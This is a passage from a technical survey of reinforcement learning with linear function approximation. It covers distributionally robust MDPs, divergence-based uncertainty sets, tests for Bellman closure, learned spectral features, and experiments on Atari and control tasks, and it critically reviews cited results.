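For b = 0.3, the boldest action has a goal probability of 0.6 and the most cautious has 0. The expected total reward under each first action follows from the design, assuming the best actions afterwards:

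| Share q diverted to failure | Boldest first action | Most cautious first action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.44 |

Acting cautiously is better once q exceeds 0.28. Liu and Xu's formula gives a threshold of 0.4, which doesn't match the rewards and transitions they list. In their simulations, LSVI-UCB also did better than the robust algorithm under small shifts and much worse under moderate or large ones.

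The test favoured the robust method because the radius was 0.5 for exactly the component and step that were later changed, and zero everywhere else. A poorly chosen radius could remove the benefit. For b = 0.1, caution becomes the better choice at q = 0.48, so exact planning with a radius of 0.3 or 0.4 would still choose the boldest action. The experiment also falls outside the general guarantee because two of the four features are always zero at the first step, which makes κ zero.

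The second experiment simulates an American put option, which gives its holder the right to sell at a price of 100 at any time within ten steps. The market price starts between 95 and 105, and rises or falls by 2 per cent at each step. The chance of a rise is 0.5 in training and ranges from 0.15 to 0.85 in the tests. With a feature dimension of 20, the robust policies earned steadier rewards across the tests. They beat LSVI-UCB when rises were much more likely than in training, which is bad for the holder because the option pays only if the price is below 100.

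The option is not a linear MDP in these features. Each price leads to only two others while the starting prices fill an interval, so by Lee and Oh's argument no finite number of features would make it one. The result suggests that the method can help when its assumptions fail, but it comes from only one simulated market.

### Penalties instead of uncertainty sets

A regularized robust MDP replaces the uncertainty set with a penalty. The adversary can pick any component distributions, but it is penalized by σ times their total variation distance from the nominal ones, weighted by the features. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* studies this problem in the online setting and reports that Tang and colleagues developed a near-optimal offline algorithm for it.

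The penalty makes the backup simpler. With a fail state of value zero, moving probability there from a state with value v gains the adversary v per unit and costs it σ. It therefore moves all the probability on states worth more than σ, and the backup becomes

rₕ(s, a) + E[ min(V(s′), σ) ], where s′ follows the nominal model.

Every component now has the same truncation level, so the learner can use a single regression without separating the components. With σ = 3, the equal mixture of x and y has a backup of (1 + 3)/2 = 2 under both of the models that were indistinguishable from the data at p = 0.5. The drawback is that the learner ignores all differences between outcomes worth more than σ.

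The same paper also penalises the learner's policy for moving away from a reference policy. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(ηQ), where a larger η means a weaker penalty. This suits continuous actions, for which finding the exact maximum can be hard. The penalty replaces the maximum in the value function with a smooth version, but d-rectangular backups stay linear because they are linear for every bounded V. The resulting algorithm, DR-RPO, has an average loss of at most about d²H²/√K, the same rate as DR-LSVI-UCB in its best case.

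### Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets

Exact robust backups are linear for d-rectangular sets with any divergence, but some are much harder to estimate. For Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the worst case for a component is the largest value over τ of

−τ log E[exp(−V/τ)] − τρ.

The learner has to regress exp(−V/τ) on the features and then take a logarithm. If V is 10 and τ is 1, the true expectation is about 0.000045. The logarithm multiplies a tiny error in this expectation by about 22,000, and an error of 0.001 would be more than 20 times the expectation itself. Liu and Xu estimate that one regression can amplify errors by a factor exponential in H, and that online regret could then grow like exp(H²).

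Ma and colleagues' 2022 offline bound for KL sets contains such an exponential factor. *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports flaws in Ma and colleagues' proofs of two main lemmas and their theorems, and calls their assumption about τ ambiguous and possibly unrealistic. The KL result in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the best τ stays above a positive limit for every next-state distribution. Taken literally, this assumption can't hold, because when the next state is certain, the expression being maximized equals V − τρ, which is largest at τ = 0.

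For chi-square divergence, the worst case is the largest value over α of

E[min(V, α)] − √(ρ Var(min(V, α))).

Estimating the variance requires a second regression on squared values, and taking its square root magnifies small errors when the variance is close to zero. Liu and Xu estimate an amplification of order H per regression, or H^H over an episode. These are weaknesses of one way of proving bounds, and they don't show that every method must have them.

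Ghosh and colleagues give bounds without these exponential factors, for general function classes that are closed under the robust operator. Their algorithm learns the dual variables as functions of the state and action, and each episode follows the most optimistic value function consistent with the data. If D measures the complexity of the possible robust Bellman errors, L is the logarithm of the sizes of the function classes, and ρ is the radius, the numbers of samples for a loss of ε are about

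- H⁵ min(H, 1/ρ)² DL/ε² for total variation;
- H⁵(1 + √ρ)² DL/ε² for chi-square;
- H⁵ρ² DL/ε² for KL.

The chi-square bound improves on H^H if the function classes can represent the dual variables. The KL bound is less convincing because it goes to zero as the radius shrinks, even though the problem at radius zero is ordinary reinforcement learning, which requires samples. The proof also needs a bound on the dual loss, and for KL that bound again depends on keeping τ away from zero.

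For d-rectangular sets with total variation, Ghosh and colleagues get an average loss of about dH² min(1/ρ, H)/√K, which is H times the leading term for We-DRIVE-U. This result must also require some coverage condition, as the two indistinguishable models show.

### Robust Q-learning with approximate closure

Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, study discounted problems where each state-action pair has its own chi-square set. Robust backups are generally not linear in this setting, and the paper doesn't assume closure. The data come from one run of a fixed policy, without restarts.

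One observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of an average square, but not of its square root. Mandal and colleagues get around this with the identity

√z = min over u > 0 of { z/(2u) + u/2 }.

For a fixed u, the right-hand side is linear in z, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate. The algorithm learns u and the dual variable as functions of features, keeping u above a small positive constant to avoid dividing by zero. It then freezes the current Q-function, fits its robust backup by regression on new data, and repeats.

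Freezing the target separates the regression from the backup. The exact robust backup shrinks earlier errors by the discount factor γ, and each fit adds a new one. The final error is therefore at most the sum of these terms:

- the initial error, multiplied by γ once per round;
- sampling error, the bias from the floor, and errors in representing u and the dual variable, all added up over the rounds;
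- at most E_Q/(1 − γ), where E_Q is the largest gap between the robust backup of a function in the class and its clipped linear fit.

E_Q plays the same role as the inherent Bellman error, except that it measures the gap to the function that regression produces instead of the nearest linear one. Mandal and colleagues stress that E_Q need not be zero even when the features represent the optimal robust Q-function exactly. With γ = 0.95, an E_Q of 0.1 can add an error of 2 to values that range from −20 to 20.

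The guarantee holds for every discount factor below 1, without the restrictions that older projection methods needed. Clipping keeps the estimates finite, but they can still be far from correct if E_Q is large. When the features are good enough for a target accuracy ε, the bound on the data needed grows like 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 64, compared with four for the finite-horizon methods above.

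## Whether suitable features exist and can be learned

Most guarantees for linear value iteration assume that the feature map satisfies some condition, at least approximately. In practice someone has to find such a map, and even checking whether a given map satisfies closure is hard. Researchers have trained features that make repeated regression more stable, but the strongest agents built on learned features don't rely on a linear value function alone.

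### Testing closure from samples

Closure must hold for every weight vector and every state-action pair, but a test can try only finitely many of each. Suppose we test a single weight vector w and transitions are deterministic, so that each sample gives the exact backup of w at one pair. If no linear function matches the backups at all n sampled pairs, closure fails, but if one does, closure may still fail at other pairs. By the symmetry argument that Mhammedi and colleagues use for spans, the chance that some linear function matches n random pairs but none matches those pairs and the next one is at most (d + 1)/(n + 1). With ten features and 1,099 pairs, this bound is 1 per cent. The test therefore limits how common mismatches are in the sampled distribution, but it does not bound the inherent Bellman error, which depends on the worst pair, however rare it is.

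Testing many weights can still miss cases where the Bellman backup isn't linear in the features. In an earlier example, two actions had identical features, but cutting off one state made their backups |w| and max(w, 0). These are equal for every positive w and differ for every negative w, so testing only positive weights would miss the failure. With d features, the best actions can depend on the signs of all d weights, so there can be 2ᵈ cases to test.

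Random transitions add another difficulty, called the double-sampling problem. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The backup is 5, but the observed targets are 0 and 10, so even a perfect fit has a mean squared error of 25. A fit that is off by 1 has an error of 26. With only one next state per state-action pair, the learner can't tell how much of the error is noise. Two independent next states from the same pair would solve this, because the product of their two errors averages to the squared misfit, but getting them usually requires a simulator.

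Some methods need less than full closure. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) defines a local inherent Bellman error, which covers only functions that nearly equal their own backups. When the true Q-function is linear, it equals its own backup, so the local error can shrink to zero even when the ordinary one is large. This helps methods that search directly for a function with a small Bellman error, but it helps LSVI less, because LSVI starts from the zero function, which differs from its own backup by the entire reward.

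### How many features an exact model needs

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every well-behaved transition model is linear in some feature map if the map can have infinitely many dimensions. A singular value decomposition writes the transition probabilities as

P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) vᵢ(s′),

with the singular values σᵢ in decreasing order. The functions uᵢ serve as features. Keeping only the first d of them gives a good approximation if the remaining σᵢ are small. If transitions are deterministic and every state is reachable, no finite map with fewer features than states is exact, by Lee and Oh's bound.

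Realizability avoids this bound but can also be hard to satisfy. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) notes that in robotics the set of reachable states often has a complicated shape. Features that represent the value functions over the whole state space would have to encode that shape, which "looks difficult to achieve".

### Building features from Bellman errors

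One approach is to start with a few features and add whatever the current fit gets wrong. Parr and colleagues analysed this for a fixed policy, using their result that linear value fitting implicitly builds a linear model of the process. The model can mispredict the reward, and it can mispredict the next features. They proved that the Bellman error of the fitted value function, meaning its backup minus itself, equals

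(reward error) + γ × (feature errors)·w.

If both errors are zero, the features are closed under the backup for that policy.

In an example chain, A leads to B, B leads to C, and C gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. If the only feature is the reward, the fitted values are 0, 0 and 1, and the Bellman error is γ at B and zero elsewhere. Adding this error as a second feature corrects the value at B and leaves an error of γ² at A, which a third feature corrects. Each added feature corrects the value one state further back, so a chain of 100 states needs 100 features.

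The true value function would also work as a single feature, but only because the model's errors cancel. It gives realizability without closure, since the true values are linear in the feature but the Bellman operator does not keep every linear function linear. At γ = 0.9, the true values at A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The reward errors are −0.33, −0.36 and 0.59, and γ times the feature errors cancels them exactly.

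Parr and colleagues also showed that eigenvectors of the transition matrix predict their own expected next values exactly, so using any set of them as features removes the feature errors. But computing eigenvectors requires the transition matrix, which a learner on a large problem doesn't have. The matrix also changes with the policy, so features that suit one policy may not suit another.

### Training a network for closure and coverage

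Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation*, train a neural network to produce features that are closed for a fixed policy π. This is easier than closure under the Bellman operator. Without a maximum over actions, the backup of φ·w is

r(s, a) + γ E[φ(s′, π(s′))]·w,

which depends linearly on w. It is therefore enough that the reward and each of the d expected next features are linear in the current features. A single matrix M and a single vector ρ must satisfy

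E[φ(s′, π(s′))] = Mφ(s, a) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·ρ.

The training loss is the squared error of these two predictions. Minimising this loss alone could produce useless features, since constant features predict their own next values perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore also maximise the logarithm of the determinant of the average φφᵀ. This logarithm is very low if the data barely cover some direction. When transitions are random, they handle the double-sampling problem by estimating the noise with a second function class, which must be able to represent the expected next features.

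They tested the method on four simulated robot tasks with camera images as input (Finger Turn Hard, Cheetah Run, Quadruped Walk and Humanoid Stand). The data were 100,000 samples from a policy that performed about a quarter as well as the one they wanted to evaluate. Linear regression on the new features predicted the target policy's value more accurately than regression on features from CURL and SPR, two methods adapted from computer vision. On some tasks, the errors with CURL and SPR features grew exponentially as the regression was repeated. The errors with the new features did not, and the predictions were competitive in accuracy with those of fitted Q-evaluation using a full neural network.

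To test whether poor coverage caused the failures of CURL and SPR, Chang and colleagues added 100,000 samples from the target policy. Value estimates using those features still diverged. Removing either the closure loss or the determinant term from their own method made its predictions worse. These results are good evidence that closure matters for deep features, though they cover only the evaluation of one known policy.

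### Learning features for the Bellman operator

With the maximum over actions, closure again involves every weight vector. Minimising the inherent Bellman error directly means choosing features against the worst weights, which in turn means finding the best linear fit for each candidate. Nabati, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Bellman Method*, avoid this nested problem by requiring closure only on average over a sample:

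1. Draw weight vectors from a normal distribution centred on the current weights, with variance 0.01.
2. Compute their backups at recorded state-action pairs.
3. Adjust the features to fit these backups, holding the backed-up weights fixed, and adjust the backed-up weights holding the features fixed.

They added the method to two deep learning agents, DQN and R2D2, and ran them on 55 Atari games. A score of 1 means human-level play. The second column covers games where exploration is hard. Thompson sampling explores by adding noise to the weights, with more noise in directions that the data cover poorly.

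| Agent | Mean score, all games | Mean score, hard exploration |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.62 | 0.24 |
| DQN, new features | 1.80 | 0.33 |
| DQN, new features and Thompson sampling | 2.23 | 0.45 |
| R2D2 | 3.21 | 0.40 |
| R2D2, new features | 3.30 | 0.45 |
| R2D2, new features and Thompson sampling | 3.53 | 0.61 |

Across all games, the features alone add 0.18 to DQN's score and 0.09 to R2D2's. The reported uncertainty is about 0.12 for each DQN score and 0.23 for each R2D2 score, so the DQN gain is somewhat larger than the uncertainty, but the R2D2 gain could easily be noise. Most of the improvement comes from combining the features with Thompson sampling.

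Nabati and colleagues also conclude that it is critical to train on a distribution of value functions. Their comparison supports this only weakly. With Thompson sampling throughout, DQN scored 1.73 when features were trained on the current weights alone and 1.82 when they were trained on the sampled weights with an ordinary squared-error loss. The larger increase, to 2.23, came from their way of optimising the loss. The method is also sensitive to the variance of the sampled weights, which they chose by a grid search.

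### Spectral features for control

Other researchers learn features from the transitions, aiming for a linear MDP instead of closure. They typically train a network to distinguish the true next state from decoys. Gao and colleagues compared several such methods on 27 simulated control tasks with body-sensor inputs and eight with image inputs. The strictly linear version, Speder, generally did worst among the spectral methods. The two best, Diff-SR and CTRL-SR, pass the features through sines and cosines and an extra layer trained on the value loss.

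Gao and colleagues attribute Speder's weakness to the information lost when finite features replace an infinite decomposition. Another of their experiments supports this explanation, since also training the features on the value loss improved performance on every task they tried. This extra training shouldn't be necessary in an exact linear MDP, because every Q-function is already linear in the features.

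Wu and Li (2026), in *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the features more structure. In their method, FaStR, each feature is the product of a state factor and an action factor, so that different actions can reuse what the network has learned about the body's motion. They compared it with CTRL-SR under otherwise identical training, and with TD-MPC2, which plans using a learned model. These are average returns over eight runs of a million frames:

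| Task | Action dimensions | TD-MPC2 | CTRL-SR | FaStR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 6 | 933 | 898 | 899 |
| Quadruped Run | 12 | 919 | 910 | 941 |
| Humanoid Walk | 21 | 589 | 394 | 591 |
| Dog Run | 38 | 181 | 505 | 538 |

The product form helps most on the humanoid. On seven other tasks, each with at most five action dimensions, FaStR matched CTRL-SR on five and did worse on two.

Wu and Li also scrambled which command drives which joint, kept the trained state encoder fixed, and retrained the rest. FaStR then scored 393.7 on Humanoid Walk, down from 591 on the original task. Scrambling the commands shouldn't make the task harder for a learner that starts from scratch, so reusing the encoder seems to lower FaStR's score by about 200 points. Wu and Li conclude that reuse doesn't lower final return, because CTRL-SR retrained from scratch scored about the same as FaStR did with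 the reused encoder.

None of these results tests linear value iteration, since FaStR also feeds its features to a nonlinear value function. Methods that aim directly for linear values use nonlinear value functions too. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives features that have an approximately linear relationship with the true value function, then relaxes the theory in its practical algorithm. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) justifies using a nonlinear function on the grounds that the linear relationship may not be exact.

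### LSVI-UCB on linearized games

John, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) ran LSVI-UCB with learned features in *Efficient, Low-Regret, Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*. They trained linear models with 512 features on two Atari games, Alien and Phoenix, and used these models in place of the games.

Their main concern was memory. LSVI-UCB recomputes its regression targets before every episode, so it has to keep the features of every action at every recorded next state. John and colleagues proposed deleting all data after every K^ρ episodes, for some ρ below 1. Memory then grows like K^ρ instead of K, while the regret bound rises from √K to K^(1−ρ/2). An adaptive version also skips learning when new data barely change the Gram matrix. After 280 episodes of linearized Alien, the results were:

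| Algorithm | Total reward | Memory (GiB) | Processor time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | 27,798 | 2.39 | 1.66 |
| Fixed resets | 27,798 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| Adaptive resets | 27,796 | 2.66 | 0.34 |

The savings from fixed resets are real, and the adaptive version's high memory use is mostly a fixed overhead. But the experiment provides little evidence about regret. All three algorithms earned an average reward of about 99.3 per episode in the first 100 episodes and again in the next 180, so none of them visibly improved. With ρ = 0.75 and a planned 500 episodes, the fixed version deleted all its data after about 106 episodes, yet it still matched LSVI-UCB's total reward to two decimal places. Either the algorithms learned almost immediately, or the choice of action hardly matters in the linearized game.

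John and colleagues also found nearly identical regret on a synthetic linear MDP with 500 states, 15 actions and 30 random features. That test is similarly easy because each random component spreads its probability over all 500 states, so the expected value of the next state hardly depends on the action.

### When the randomness is outside the learner's control

In some problems the structure is known in advance. For example, a shop chooses how much stock to order, but its orders don't affect demand. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study such problems in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* The state has a part the learner controls, such as the stock level, and an exogenous part, such as demand or a market price, which evolves on its own. The learner knows the rewards and how the controlled part responds, so it only has to learn the exogenous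 process.

Suppose the shop buys units at 3 and sells them at 5, and unsold units are worthless. If it orders ten and demand is seven, it earns 35 − 30 = 5. It can also work out that ordering seven would have earned 14 and ordering five would have earned 10. Every episode therefore gives information about every policy, so the learner does not need to explore. This depends on seeing the demand itself, because a shop that orders five and sells out learns only that demand was at least five.

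Their algorithm, LSVI-PE, uses features of the stock level just after the action and before the next demand arrives. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the exogenous transition probabilities from how often each exogenous state has followed each other one.
2. Working backward, compute the expected value of acting greedily from a set of anchor stock levels.
3. Fit a separate weight vector to these values for each exogenous state.
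4. Play the greedy policy for one episode, without a bonus or added noise, and update the counts.

With d well-spread anchors and X exogenous states, the regret is at most about XH√(dK). For d = H = X = 10, the average loss falls to 1 after about 10⁵ episodes, compared with 10⁷ for LSVI-UCB, although this learner starts out knowing much more. X can be large, since ten products with ten demand levels each have 10¹⁰ joint demand states. Liang and colleagues also prove that if the rewards or the controlled dynamics are unknown, every purely greedy algorithm has regret proportional to K on some problem.

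The guarantee still requires a form of closure. Under every policy, a matrix that never lengthens a vector must map each anchor's features to the features one step later. Liang and colleagues say that storage problems naturally give such linear maps. In their storage experiment, LSVI-PE had lower regret than an optimistic version at all three horizons. The features in that experiment interpolate between grid levels, with one indicator per level. But if a policy moves two neighbouring levels to the same one, the matrix maps both indicators to a single indicator. The sum of the two indicators has length √2, and the matrix maps it to a vector of length 2, so the condition fails.

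The algorithm probably succeeded in that experiment for a simpler reason. Interpolation is a form of averaging, so by Gordon's argument it can't increase the largest error, even without closure. When closure holds only approximately and the anchors are well spread, their bound adds a per-episode loss of about H times the inherent Bellman error.

### Explanation or practical guide

These assumptions are arguably too fragile to guide practice. Nobody can verify closure on a large problem, and adding one feature can break it. The best-performing agents built on spectral features use nonlinear value functions, which the linear guarantees don't cover. Where linear value iteration works well, as in the storage problem, averaging may be the reason.

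The assumptions can be defended as useful idealizations because they predict when repeated regression fails. Consistent with this, Chang and colleagues found that regression stayed stable with features trained for closure where it became unstable with others. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) offers a theoretical parallel in its two methods for refining a value estimate. The error bound for the method that uses complete observed returns doesn't require closure, while the bound for the method that uses one-step backups includes an inherent Bellman error.

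The second view has better support, but it justifies only modest use of the theory. Closure is a reasonable training target, and a lack of it is a good first explanation to check when value estimates grow without limit. An engineer can look for such growth by repeating the regression many more times than necessary and watching the predictions. Stable predictions can still be wrong, because a method can converge to a bad answer, as in Bertsekas's example.
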